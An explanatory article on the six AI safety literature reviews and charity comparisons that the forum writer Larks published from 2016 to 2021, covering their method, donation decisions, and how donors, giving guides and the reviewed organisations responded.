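# How Larks' AI safety charity comparisons were received and used by donors, 2016 to today

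## What the reviews offered a donor

Between December 2016 and December 2021, a forum writer known as Larks published six yearly reviews of AI safety research to help donors choose between AI safety organisations. Larks used the term AI safety for research that tries to keep future AI systems, at or beyond human level, from causing a catastrophe as large as human extinction. The reviews appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites with overlapping readerships. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good, and LessWrong is about reasoning and AI.

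Larks wrote mainly for individual donors, who give their own money, usually in December, and have no staff to research charities for them. Larks assumed these donors had already chosen AI risk as a cause, and did not compare AI safety with alternatives such as malaria nets.

### The choice in 2016

By late 2016 such a donor had several places to send money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did abstract mathematics that it hoped would underpin safe AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), part of Oxford University and led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, produced technical papers and worked on strategy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which was much smaller, studied how AI and other global dangers might play out. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). AI Impacts, also small, worked on questions such as when human-level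 AI might arrive. In August the computer scientist Stuart Russell had opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

Donors already had some assessments of single organisations. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in these years, had investigated MIRI, published a lukewarm verdict and granted MIRI $500,000. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, had publicly explained why he was giving to MIRI. Larks pointed out that neither document helped donors choose between organisations. Open Philanthropy had not compared giving to MIRI with giving to anyone else. Cotton-Barratt could not properly donate to his own employer, so his preference for MIRI gave donors almost no information about whether it was a better choice than FHI.

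Larks had seen nobody else compare AI safety charities, and so did so. Larks took as models GiveWell, which estimates how much good global health charities do per dollar, and securities analysts, who read company reports so that investors don't have to. At least one reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, said it addressed exactly the problem they had recently been debating.

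### The procedure

Larks began by collecting the year's papers, counting the year from December to November because a review written in December would otherwise miss a month of output every year. Larks gave weight mainly to published research and largely left out blog posts, conferences and public outreach, partly because an outsider can't easily tell what they achieve. Larks also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical papers do this better than publicity.

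Larks then read the papers (not all of them, and not all in depth) and judged each one on insight and replaceability. Insight meant how much the paper added to our understanding of the strategic situation, or to solving a problem that a safe AI would have to solve. Replaceability meant whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written the paper anyway, in which case a donor gained very little by funding it. This second test weighed heavily in the reviews, and it favoured research too unusual for any ordinary computer science department to take on.

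Larks also had to decide which organisation to credit for each paper, since nearly all had several authors, often at different institutions. Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's employer, because in most academic fields the first author does most of the work. If an author had posts at both a university and a risk-focused organisation, Larks credited the organisation. Larks conceded that this rule penalises the wrong thing if outside co-authors are valuable in themselves because they bring new people into the field.

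After assigning the papers, Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget. From 2018, Larks also compared the money each organisation held with its planned spending, as a rough sign of how urgently it needed more. In the 2021 review, for example, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, had about $6.6m in cash and pledges and a planned budget of $3.6m, enough for about 1.8 years of spending.

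Dividing an organisation's output by its budget shows what an average dollar bought last year, but a donor wants to know what the next dollar will buy. The two can differ widely if the organisation has already hired its best people. In its MIRI investigation, Open Philanthropy had tried to estimate the effect of new money by asking for papers from recent recruits, since more funding would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was probably a mistake, because a research group can hire productive newcomers while its founders slow down, just as a company can buy growth to hide the decline of its core business. That is a fair reason to look at the whole organisation, but its average output per dollar still doesn't predict what new money will achieve. Larks used judgement to estimate that. In 2016 this included a hunch that very small groups lose some of their advantages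 as they grow, while larger ones have already gone through that change. The best work of the year at both MIRI and FHI had come from people other than the founders, which Larks took as a good sign for giving both organisations more money.

Larks considered whether donors should find the best researchers and pay them directly, but preferred to rate organisations because the comparison keeps them accountable. Larks also argued that if only the skill of individual researchers mattered, the choice of organisation would hardly matter, because broadly the same people would get hired somewhere. If the choice does matter, then organisations differ in quality and someone should judge them.

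### What Larks conceded at the start

Larks opened the 2016 review with its weaknesses. GiveWell can compare very different health programmes by years of life gained, and an investor can look at profit. The reviews had no such common unit, because nobody can measure how much a paper on decision theory lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so Larks told readers to expect "a lot of judgement". Some of those judgements had little basis, which Larks usually admitted alongside them. Larks admitted to not really following the maths in one MIRI paper and to not having read a report from another group. A year later Larks wrote of having once again failed to turn charity selection into a science.

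The method also favoured older organisations, because a group that opened in August has no papers by December, however good its people are. Larks argued in 2016 that most of the new groups already had enough money to run for a few years, so a donor could wait and see what they produced. CHAI, the clearest case, had more than $5m in initial funding, and Larks thought that if this wasn't enough to produce a substantial amount of research, a little more was unlikely to help. Larks allowed for one exception, where a little more money would let a group assemble a critical mass of talent and so achieve far more.

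From 2017 Larks openly defended the bias against new organisations, arguing that they should get their money from people who know them closely, as start-ups do, and move on to less expert donors once they have a record that strangers can check. This arrangement suits a donor who knows nobody in the field, but it means the reviews had the least to offer on young groups, where a modest gift might have made the most difference.

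CSER had a related problem. The organization's founders had announced it in 2012, but in December 2016 its website still listed no published research. CSER told Larks that several papers were in peer review. Larks could not evaluate papers that were not public, and encouraged CSER to publish so that donors could consider CSER later.

### MIRI against FHI

In the 2016 review, Larks mainly compared MIRI with FHI. MIRI spent about $1.75m that year, and FHI spent £1.1m, which Larks converted to roughly $1.4m.

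Larks ended the review by naming what were in effect the year's five most valuable pieces of work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of safety problems that mainstream machine learning researchers could start on, came mostly from Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley, so it didn't count in favor of any of the charities. The other four were divided among the charities as follows.

| Work | What it contributed | Who got the credit |
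|---|---|---|
| *Logical Induction* | A way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted | MIRI |
| *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* | A proof that lets two equally powerful agents draw reliable conclusions about each other | MIRI |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | A class of agents that each treat the others' actual behaviour as possible | MIRI in part; the lead author worked elsewhere |
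| Papers on interruptibility | Learning systems that people can stop and redirect | FHI, with Google's AI company DeepMind |

*Logical Induction* impressed Larks most. It describes a market in which traders buy and sell claims on mathematical statements, and requires that no trader be able to exploit the prices very much. Many desirable properties follow from this requirement. Larks was more guarded about the interruptibility papers, having understood the aim to be an AI that would not resist being switched off, while the new papers seemed to deal only with interruptions during training. Larks decided to trust that the research direction made sense, and gave extra weight to the collaboration with DeepMind.

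MIRI was ahead on a simple count, but Larks weighed arguments for each organisation instead. FHI's work seemed more likely to be useful because it addressed the problem of controlling an AI more directly. MIRI's programme could turn out to be irrelevant if, for instance, general AI came simply from adding enough layers to a neural network. But Larks believed that nobody else would take up MIRI's research if MIRI dropped it, and that MIRI's work was more vital than FHI's if MIRI was right about the problem.

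Larks never wrote this as a formula, but the argument has the shape of a product:

value of the research ≈ chance that it bears on the real problem × importance if it does × chance that nobody else would do it

FHI did better on the first factor and MIRI on the other two, but Larks put no numbers on any of them. A reader who thought MIRI's approach was very unlikely to work could accept every other judgement in the review and still reach the opposite conclusion. MIRI spent about a quarter more than FHI, but that difference matters little given the uncertainty in each of the three factors.

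Larks' decision was to give to both, leaning somewhat towards MIRI, and to make a smaller donation to GCRI.

The gift to GCRI shows how Larks weighed a charity's output against its budget. No GCRI paper made the list of the year's best, but GCRI had spent only about $170,000, roughly a tenth of MIRI's budget, and had produced several pieces that Larks rated well. In one, GCRI argued that talk of an AI "arms race" works against a culture of safety, and Larks credited that piece with significantly informing their own thinking. When budgets differ by a factor of ten, even a rough judgement of output can support a conclusion about value for money.

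### The decision in cipher

At the end of the 2016 review, Larks wrote the donation decision in rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that MIRI becomes ZVEV. Readers could easily decode it with a free website, but the cipher let them reach their own conclusion before seeing Larks' choice.

Larks kept the encoding and became more insistent about its purpose. The 2018 introduction told readers to pick the sections that interested them but advised against skipping to the conclusions. By 2019 Larks "strongly" recommended that readers make up their own minds before decoding. Larks repeatedly said the aim was to encourage independent decision-making, and in 2017 gave a more specific reason. Nick Beckstead was then both an officer at Open Philanthropy and the manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes grants to reduce long-term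 risks including AI. Larks thought Beckstead probably knew more about the subject, but did not want the vitality of the field to depend on a single person. If donors had all copied Larks, they too would have depended on one person's judgment, though on a smaller scale.

A review gave donors evidence, in plain text and at great length, and a tip, in cipher and usually much shorter. Larks clearly meant the evidence to come first, but readers may not have used the reviews that way. Anyone assessing the reviews' influence therefore has to distinguish donors' use of the evidence from their use of the tip.

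The tip also changed over time, so an old one was a poor guide. In 2017 Larks gave significant sums to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. In 2018 Larks gave to CHAI and GCRI, and dropped MIRI largely because it had stopped publishing most of its research. Larks added the Long-Term Future Fund to the list in 2019 because it could reach small projects that an individual donor could not fund alone. In 2021 Larks chose the fund, but added that nobody should read the decision as a recommendation because of the conflicts of interest Larks had by then.

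### How the series grew

The field grew quickly, and the reviews grew with it. Larks sent draft sections to six organisations in 2016 and to at least 22 in 2021. The EA Forum listed the 2020 review as a 68-minute read, and by then Larks was telling people not to read from start to finish. From 2019, each summarised paper had a searchable topic tag, such as forecasting or strategy, and a short section pointed newcomers to introductory articles on AI risk.

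The last review, which Larks posted on 23 December 2021, had a broader aim than the first. It was meant to let someone who had ignored the field all year read it, follow the links, and be about as well placed to donate as anyone could be without interviewing researchers in person. Larks also used a new kind of evidence, asking the organisations which other group they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer. Some of those who named it may have hoped for a grant from it, but Larks thought this a weak motive, since any one organisation could expect only a small share of the extra money, and counted the answers as significant evidence in the fund's favour.

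## How donors, donor guides and newcomers used them

Some readers wanted help choosing a charity to donate to. Others were writing a newsletter or a giving guide and needed something on AI to send their own readers to. Many had no donation in mind and wanted to know what the field had done that year. Larks wrote the reviews for donors, but donors left the least public evidence of how they used them.

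### Choosing a charity

One commenter on the 2020 review wrote that it had moved them further towards giving to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Larks had argued that donors give to the LTFF to reach small projects they can't find themselves, so its grants to large organisations they wouldn't have picked are in effect a mild tax. The commenter found this reasonable but said they wouldn't feel taxed as long as a meaningful share of the money went to projects they would otherwise never have heard of.

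Another commenter used the same review when they needed to assess more organisations quickly, because Every.org, a website for donating to charities, had started matching gifts. They called the review a great reference for this, but didn't say which charities they chose. A third commenter described the information as extremely useful for deciding which AI charities to support. They may well have donated, but they didn't say so.

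A commenter on the 2019 review said it would inform their donations, but they found it hard to say how much difference it would make because they were already likely to give to some of the organisations and funds that Larks favoured. Many of Larks' readers were probably in the same position, since they belonged to the community that already supported these charities. If such a reader gives $1,000 to a charity that Larks praised, they may not know whether they would have given it without the review.

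Donors' agreement with the reviews is easily mistaken for evidence of influence, as a comment on the 2017 review shows. The commenter praised the review, said they strongly agreed with Larks, and reported giving to GCRI the year before and to MIRI that year. Larks gave significant sums to the same two charities in 2017. But the commenter attributed the MIRI gift to their own good experience of working there. Without that explanation, the comment would look like some of the best evidence that the reviews influenced donations.

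At least some readers decoded the tip. In the encoded part of the 2019 review, Larks wished that individual donors had a practical way to fund PhD students. A commenter replied in the same cipher to avoid spoiling the conclusion for others. They argued that choosing a few scholarship holders from about a hundred applicants is not so different from choosing interns, as two of the reviewed research groups already did.

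The 2019 review ended by asking readers to tell both Larks and the charities if it had informed their giving. Of the 28 comments on the EA Forum copy, one said it had, with a caveat. Donors seldom explain their decisions in public, so the lack of other reports is only weak evidence that the review didn't affect the other commenters' giving. None of the donors described here said how much they gave.

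### Newsletters and giving guides

MIRI shared the first review with its readers within weeks. The *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2016) gave it one line under general updates and left out the verdict. The newsletter opened with MIRI's fundraiser, then halfway to its $160,000 goal, and referred potential donors who wanted an outside perspective to Owen Cotton-Barratt's post about giving to MIRI. An endorsement is presumably more useful to a charity in the last weeks of a fundraiser than a comparison with its rivals, even a fairly favourable one.

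A year later, an update to 80,000 Hours' *The effective altruism guide to donating this giving season* mentioned that a contributor to the EA Forum had again investigated AI charities, but didn't name Larks or give any of the conclusions. The mention came last, after a recommendation of EA Funds, a group of pooled funds that includes the LTFF, and a reminder to read Nick Beckstead's account of where he was giving. That same month, Larks was worried about the field depending too heavily on Beckstead's judgement.

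Larks also reached donors outside effective altruism through Giving Compass, a website that directs donors to reading material. Giving Compass reposted part of the 2017 conclusion, including the views that MIRI was a long-shot bet but basically irreplaceable and that GCRI was notably productive for its budget. It left out the encoded decision but linked to the full review, so readers saw some of the reasoning before they could look up the decision, which is roughly the order Larks wanted.

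The *EA Newsletter* (2018) recommended the 2017 review in January, after most people had made their year-end gifts, as a way to catch up on the field. It told subscribers that developments in AI safety were hard to keep track of, or even to understand, and that the review did a great job of filling the gaps.

Rohin Shah recommended the reviews to donors most directly. Shah edited the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and listed the 2019 review among that week's highlights. Shah wrote that anyone who wanted to donate to an organisation working on AI alignment or existential risk should read it, and repeated the advice almost unchanged in 2020. Shah knew the research well enough to notice errors, so this recommendation is worth more than one from a general giving site. But in 2019 Shah worked at CHAI, which Larks rated highly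 and planned to fund, and the review's section on CHAI mentioned Shah's newsletter.

### The guide for lazy donors

In December 2019 Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in effective altruism, published *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* on Slate Star Codex for people who had meant to donate that year but hadn't yet. The guide ordered the options by how much effort they took. The easiest was to give to EA Funds, splitting the money equally between its four funds if choosing among them was too much work. Next came published evaluations: GiveWell for global health, Animal Charity Evaluators for animals, Larks for AI safety and a Vox report for climate change.

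Alexander wrote that readers who only wanted to know which charities Larks liked best could search the review for the word "conclusions" and decode the text. For readers who didn't want to do that, he linked to the donation page of Larks' "top recommended charity".

Larks had not named a top charity in 2019. The decoded text plans gifts to four recipients, with no ranking and no amounts:

| Recipient | Larks' reason for giving | Larks' reservation |
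|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Impressive output, and potentially good at working with mainstream machine learning researchers | Large cash reserves, and much of the work on nearer-term issues |
| GCRI | Impressive past output on a low budget | Output had fallen in 2019, which was meant to be a year of expansion |
| Ought, which worked on supervising how an AI reaches its answers | One of few chances to fund technical safety work directly | None stated |
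| LTFF | Reaches small projects that individual donors can't fund | Larks disagreed with some of its grants |

Alexander's text doesn't name the charity behind the link. A reader who donated through it gave everything to one charity, while Larks had planned to split the money among four. The reader also missed Larks' reservations, some of them important. CHAI held about $4.65m against a planned budget of $2.15m, or 2.2 years of spending, and Larks was generally sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months in reserve. Larks was giving to GCRI partly in the hope that the year's drop in output was an accident of timing, and wanted to see more output the following year.

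The link also undid the purpose of the cipher, since it let readers give money without reading either the review or the decision.

Alexander differed from Larks on MIRI, which Larks had declined to fund that year because it disclosed so little. Alexander included it near the end of the guide, among charities for people who "aren't actually lazy at all". Alexander agreed that MIRI was secretive, and said the decision to give would probably depend on whether the donor trusted MIRI, as Alexander did. In the comments, Alexander explained that the guide put personal interests last and "formal evaluations by respected experts" first. That description fits GiveWell better than Larks, who relied mostly on personal judgement. Alexander did warn at the start of the guide that the evaluations came from people Alexander mostly trusted, and that Alexander had not fully checked them.

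The guide drew 181 comments, many about arts funding, voting systems or MIRI. A few commenters had clearly opened the review. When one suggested the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which worked on preventing future suffering, a commenter called Cliff replied that Larks had covered it and had called its suffering-focused ethics misguided, but added, "I donate to them." When someone objected to MIRI's secrecy, Cliff pointed them to the discussion in the review, and another commenter learned from the review that MIRI was keeping most of its research private.

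Another reader of the guide was willing to sacrifice quite a lot to donate but admitted having no motivation to research charities, and was glad there were organisations they could trust to do it. The reader was referring to GiveWell, but such donors are also the most likely to use a one-click link and the least likely to comment on a literature review afterwards.

The number of people who clicked is unknown. Even a sudden rise in donations to the LTFF that December would be hard to attribute to Larks, because donors who chose Alexander's laziest option and split their gift equally would have sent a quarter of it there anyway.

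### A map of the field

From the start, some readers valued the reviews more for their coverage than for their advice. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the 2016 review was pleased to find a bibliography and said the review would help both donors and people who wanted an overview of research at MIRI and FHI. Four years later, the commenter who was leaning towards the LTFF also thanked Larks for covering interesting papers they had missed.

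Readers who wanted an overview of the field also noticed omissions. One asked whether the 2020 review would be more complete if it included the ethical standards that engineering bodies and governments were publishing, and cited a count of more than 70 sets of AI principles. Larks chose what to cover mainly by asking which organisations a donor might fund. Those documents don't help a donor choose between MIRI and CHAI, but someone trying to learn what was happening in AI ethics could fairly call their absence a gap.

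Shah had seen this problem in 2019. In the same newsletter item that sent donors to the review, Shah suggested that a different kind of overview might better serve people who wanted to build their own detailed picture of alignment research, and was thinking of writing one. Shah also called the review a stark demonstration of how much work the newsletter didn't cover, because Larks included many papers on other existential risks. The review was therefore broader than a specialist needed, and it was organised by employer, although a specialist would care more about ideas.

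The strongest official recognition was also for the reviews as a summary. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the EA Forum, gave the 2018 review first place and $999 in its prize for the best posts of December 2018. The six voters were three forum moderators and the three users with the most karma when the forum relaunched. They used their own criteria to approve any posts they thought deserved a prize, then held a runoff to break ties.

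When CEA announced the result, it called the review an elegant summary of a complicated cause area, said it was useful to people who wanted to learn about AI alignment, and hoped other authors would copy it. It praised Larks for explaining how to read the post, disclosing connections with AI organisations, and hiding the conclusions so that readers could draw their own first. CEA judged the review by whether it informed readers before trying to persuade them. In the announcement, CEA did not assess whether Larks had picked the right charities or whether anyone had given to them.

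LessWrong users later voted on the best posts of 2018, and the review placed in the top ten of the 20 AI posts on the ballot. That is not very selective, but the voters were judging posts that had had time to become outdated.

After Larks' last review, other people surveyed the field for a different purpose. Thomas and Eli (2022) spent about 75 hours on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which describes who was working on what. They listed Larks' reviews among six earlier overviews, but began by saying that no good source of this kind existed and that one was clearly needed. They recorded each group's size, approach and the problem it focused on, and gave frank opinions on whether the approach would work. They did not compare output with budgets or tell donors whom to fund. Two people who knew Larks' series evidently did not think, about seven months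 after its final post, that it answered the question a new researcher would ask.

A year later, a "shallow review" of live research agendas said that, unlike the "late Larks reviews", it was not mainly meant to direct donations. It sorted research by agenda and listed for each a one-line summary, some of the people involved, recent outputs, known critiques and, where possible, staff numbers and available funding. Like Larks's reviews, it warned that it was far too long to read through and told readers to search it.

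They included a sentence for donors, which suggested Manifund (a platform for funding projects), MATS (a training programme for researchers), the LTFF or, for large sums, Lightspeed (another grant-making scheme). They reasoned that donors could use specialist grant-makers for free. Larks had reached a similar position by 2021. Donors who took this advice had much less need for a comparison of charities, because the fund managers would make it for them.

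### Karma and Larks' own account

Karma, the weighted total of readers' votes, was the number Larks could see most easily for most of the series. In December 2017, a commenter noted that the first review was tied as the most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history. The next month, the *EA Newsletter* called it the most upvoted without mentioning the tie. The 2017 review has 43 points and 17 comments, the 2019 review has 147 and 28, the 2020 review has 155 and 16, and the last review has 176 and 18.

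The rise in points is weak evidence that the later reviews were more useful, since the forum relaunched in 2018 and its readership changed. Comparing the reviews with other posts by the same author is more informative. Two months before the 2020 review, Larks got 186 points and 80 comments for an essay advising CEA and local groups. In 2023 Larks got 133 points and 89 comments for a bare link to the news that OpenAI had fired Sam Altman. People vote for a post because they enjoyed it, admire the effort or want others to see it, and they can do so without donating or reading a 73-minute review in full.

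Some time after the series ended, Larks wrote in an EA Forum thread that it had never been clear how many people the reviews were helping. They had received a lot of karma, but so had many posts that took far less effort, and Larks had few other ways to find out. A reader connected with Manifund replied that they had appreciated the assessments and would be open to paying Larks retroactively or commissioning reports for 2022 and 2023. Willingness to pay is stronger evidence of value than an upvote, though the money would have been for the reviews and not for the charities in them.

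When asked whether donors had said they benefited from the reviews or made particular decisions because of them, Larks said that some had, sometimes years later, but generally without giving a figure. Public comments therefore undercount the donors who found the reviews useful, and even Larks could not estimate by how much. The delay also makes these donors' accounts harder to use, because after several years a donor may remember that a review helped but not what they would have done without it.

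Larks' highlight was learning that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had once mentioned the work. Larks heard about this long afterwards and knew of nothing specific Suleyman did as a result.

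## How the reviewed organisations answered

Organisations could comment on a draft of Larks' review before it was published, and their staff could reply publicly afterwards. The comments on drafts are not public, though Larks' text shows some traces of them.

### Before publication

CSER could not look at the 2016 draft because of its annual conference. The next year Larks sent MIRI, CSER, GCRI and AI Impacts the sections about them.

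Larks also asked MIRI for its top achievements of 2017, and MIRI pointed to results on its research forum, including one about how agents can stably model each other. Larks accepted these as evidence that MIRI was still doing research, but declined to review them until MIRI wrote them up as papers, because outsiders can hardly judge work in progress. Larks told readers that MIRI would look much more productive than in 2016 if they counted the forum posts, but somewhat less productive if they counted only papers.

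A similar exchange changed the 2019 review. Two academic philosophers had criticised MIRI's decision theory, and Larks thought they had shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. MIRI suggested mentioning that *The Journal of Philosophy* had recently accepted one of MIRI's papers. Larks did so and told readers that MIRI had suggested it, so that they could discount it.

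In 2017 FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the review. Larks agreed not to say whether it was a good place to donate, but described a few of its papers and added that it would otherwise have been a strong candidate. In 2019 FHI did not reply to Larks' emails about donations. By 2021 Oxford had apparently banned it from fundraising, for reasons Larks did not know, and it could not share its finances. This made it very hard to repeat the main comparison of the 2016 review, which was between FHI and MIRI.

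### CSER and the missing years

In 2017 Larks recalled criticising CSER for producing no online research "over several years", and noted that it now had a page listing some. CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, replied in the comments that he should have answered this a year earlier. CSER's first researcher had arrived in autumn 2015, so it had been doing research for about a year at the time of the first review. Before the researcher arrived, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the only employee, part-time and shared with FHI, and had spent his time on grant applications, planning and lectures. He thought it unreasonable to expect new researchers in an unfamiliar field to get papers through peer review within a year.

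Larks had dated CSER from the founders' announcement in 2012, while Ó hÉigeartaigh dated it from the arrival of its first researcher. The later date is better for judging how productive CSER's researchers were, but a donor might still want to know that CSER took about three years to hire its first researcher.

Larks corrected some CSER figures in the 2017 post a few days after publication, but left the sentence about several years unchanged. In 2018 Larks acknowledged that CSER might have done much of its work in earlier years and released it later, and Ó hÉigeartaigh confirmed this. Most of CSER's researchers had started in mid-2016, so he considered 2018 a better guide to its normal output and expected 2019 to be higher. By 2019 Larks' short description of CSER included the date of its first hire.

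Ó hÉigeartaigh also listed 14 publications from the period that were missing from the 2018 review. He labelled only two as being about AI. Four concerned biodiversity or farming, and others dealt with animal cognition or disaster law. Larks had warned that the reviews covered such work only in passing, and the list gave donors who cared only about AI little reason to change their view of CSER.

A more useful exchange followed when another reader asked which papers Ó hÉigeartaigh was proudest of, and which ones CSER would count as a success if it could keep producing others like them. He picked out four:

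- a paper that classified global catastrophes by the critical systems they would disrupt
- a survey of emerging issues in biological engineering, which CSER presented at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention
- a report on malicious uses of AI
- a paper on representing future generations in politics; while its authors were still finishing it, CSER helped one of them and a team of students to set up a group in the British parliament, as the paper recommended

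He then described the work he hoped CSER would continue, such as new ways to anticipate risks and recommendations that CSER could help to carry out. The reader called the answer incredibly helpful. Donors could learn from it that CSER measured itself partly by what institutions did with its advice, and could decide whether they shared that aim. They could not have learned this from the review, because Larks judged organisations by their papers and gave little weight to policy work.

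### A director's case for another charity

Ó hÉigeartaigh also used the threads to raise support for GCRI, where he did not work. In December 2016 he encouraged readers to consider funding it. He said it had done useful analysis on a very small budget, and that its staff had shared their expertise generously and introduced him and others at FHI and CSER to specialists in biosecurity and risk analysis. He added that GCRI was less able than some of the other groups to attract major funders, so nobody had yet seen what it could do with more money and some security. He conceded that the argument was weaker for a donor who cared only about AI.

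A year later he repeated the comment word for word, said it now held more strongly, and added that GCRI was working with very short funding horizons.

This is better evidence than most of what staff wrote in the threads, because CSER and GCRI could be competing for the same donors. He did have a milder interest, since his colleagues benefited from GCRI's contacts, but he disclosed it. His comments can't explain Larks' own gifts to GCRI in those two years, because Larks had already announced them in the posts he was replying to. No donor replied to him on the EA Forum to say they had followed his advice.

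### FRI and its label

Kaj Sotala asked Larks in 2016 to add FRI and listed some of its recent papers. Another commenter asked him to disclose any connection in future. Sotala replied that he had thought the connection was obvious from the links, and confirmed that he worked for FRI. When he listed two more papers in 2017, he said he had written them for FRI and asked Larks to include it the following year, which Larks did.

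Larks' 2018 entry on FRI wasn't entirely welcome. Larks wrote that FRI had in the past been "rather negative utilitarian", meaning it held that reducing suffering is all that matters, and called this doctrine absurd and potentially dangerous. It worries people who want to prevent extinction, because a world without people would contain no human suffering. FRI's research on why groups with different values should cooperate somewhat reassured Larks.

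Sotala replied that FRI's staff were "suffering-focused", a term for views that give special weight to suffering. He said that negative utilitarianism was the most extreme of these views, that some of his colleagues leaned towards it and many disagreed with it, and that he had moved away from it himself. He also pointed to an article arguing that even people with suffering-focused views could have reason to help prevent extinction, and said that FRI tried to discourage others who shared its concerns from doing anything rash.

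In the 2019 review, Larks used FRI's own term, "suffering-focused ethics", which gave donors a more accurate account of what FRI's staff believed. Larks still thought the view "quite misguided", but added that FRI seemed to have approached it thoughtfully. Sotala's comment or private correspondence may have prompted the change in wording.

### The fund's clarifications

In 2019 Larks examined the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in some detail. CEA had to approve these grants, and the fund described its April round as recommendations that still had to pass CEA's checks (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Larks reported that the fund's managers had recommended $300,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. The fund had paid only half, because CEA did not approve the second grant, which a private donor covered instead.

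One of the fund's managers commented that this was correct as written but needed explaining. CEA was still considering the grant, and had not rejected it, when the private donor stepped in. The manager expected CEA would have approved it.

Larks had also criticised the managers for resubmitting a grant that had drawn harsh criticism on the forum. The manager replied that they had not endorsed the grant a second time; practical difficulties had delayed CEA's assessment until the next round, when CEA turned it down. The manager also posted an updated chart of where the fund's money went, which at first mistakenly showed the number of grants and was then corrected to show the amounts.

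These clarifications matter because Larks had concluded from the two cases that CEA's rejections improved the process, and was less worried about wasted money if CEA would keep blocking weak grants. If CEA was about to approve the CFAR grant, donors have one fewer example of CEA acting as a check. Larks' text still gives the original account, so donors have to read the comments to learn of the clarifications.

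The manager complained mildly that some of the fund's corrections were missing from the final version, then clarified that the fund had not yet sent them, so Larks was not at fault. An outsider could not have known this, because Larks and the fund exchanged drafts privately.

In the same thread, a reader asked about MIRI's spending, having divided Larks' figure of $6m for 2019 by 18 staff to get about $333,000 each. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff and would probably spend a little under $6m. The reader then used MIRI's 2020 staff budget and got $182,000 each. The officer explained that this was still too high because the budget included interns, contractors and people MIRI had not yet hired, and they settled on roughly $142,000. The first figure covered all of MIRI's costs, including rent, and the last covered only pay, so the reader's mistake was smaller than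 the difference between them suggests.

### Corrections in the last two reviews

AI Impacts published much of its research on pages it updated continuously, like a wiki, so outsiders such as Larks could not easily tell which work belonged to a given year. In the comments on the 2020 review, someone at AI Impacts linked to a new page listing the year's work, said it should be more representative than the posts Larks had listed, and admitted that the wiki format was annoying.

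The 2021 thread has the clearest example of a comment leading Larks to correct a review. Larks had written that the board of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, also advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A BERI insider objected that this was out of date, and that such an overlap would be a serious conflict of interest because BERI received a lot of money through the fund. Larks changed both copies of the review. In a later survey, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin asked readers to point out any errors and promised to edit.

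Ought started by testing whether people could solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts, and by 2021 it was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. A reader said Elicit seemed cool but didn't feel related to alignment.

An Ought co-founder gave two answers. The first was that Elicit tested whether splitting a task into steps that people understand could work as well as training an AI end to end, which means rewarding it for good final results. To answer a scientific question, for example, Elicit might generate smaller questions, find relevant papers, answer each question from the abstracts and then combine the answers. Ought thought that if this approach worked as well, it could be a safer way to build powerful AI. The second answer was that AI should help people with research and policy at least as much as it helps them with goals that are easier to measure,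 such as clicks or profit.

The first answer gave donors a way to judge Ought later, since its approach would fail if splitting tasks couldn't perform as well as end-to-end training. The second would apply to almost any good research tool. Neither answer was evidence that the approach worked, but donors could now see what question they would be funding Ought to investigate.

### Researchers on their own papers

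Some replies dealt with Larks' reading of a particular paper. In 2017 Larks was puzzled by a result from Andrew Critch about two people with different beliefs who agree to build an AI together. Over time the AI gives more weight to the values of whoever made better predictions. Larks asked why anyone would accept an AI that might decide they were a fool and ignore them.

A researcher whose work Larks had reviewed explained the result as a bet. Suppose Alice is sure that a nearby star system has more than ten planets, and Bob is sure that it has fewer. An AI that will serve whichever of them is right looks like an excellent deal to both, because each expects to win. This explains why they would agree to it, though Larks could reply that wiser negotiators would refuse to stake their values on a bet. The researcher then asked Larks to consider another of their papers, admitting that this might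 look like self-advertisement.

In 2021 a commenter asked why Larks had twice left out infra-Bayesianism, a line of mathematical research on how agents should learn and decide. Larks conceded that it seemed to belong with MIRI's work and said they might add it later. The commenter pointed out that MIRI had named it among its most interesting public work of 2020. A donor who relied only on the review would have judged MIRI without considering some of the work MIRI valued most.

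### Replies from interested parties

Staff had an obvious reason to correct only the mistakes that hurt their organisation. They told Larks about papers the reviews had missed and gave innocent explanations for things that looked bad. In the replies described here, nobody said that an organisation deserved less credit. If organisations report only the errors that hurt them, a review can end up too generous overall even though each correction makes it more accurate on that point.

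Donors could check some of these claims more easily than others. They could look up CSER's publications, but nobody outside CEA could check whether it would have approved the CFAR grant, and donors reading in December 2018 could not yet check CSER's forecast of higher output in 2019.

The comments also favoured organisations whose staff read the EA Forum and had time to reply. A university group that never replied might have had an equally good explanation for a year with little output. Donors should not judge a group's research by whether or how quickly it replied.

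### Asking organisations about each other

In 2021 Larks got around part of this problem by asking organisations about each other, and reported the answers in a new section called "Organisation Second Preference". Larks reasoned that people in the field knew things an outsider could not easily learn, including which research directions were promising and which colleagues were good. Asking about other organisations also kept respondents from recommending their own.

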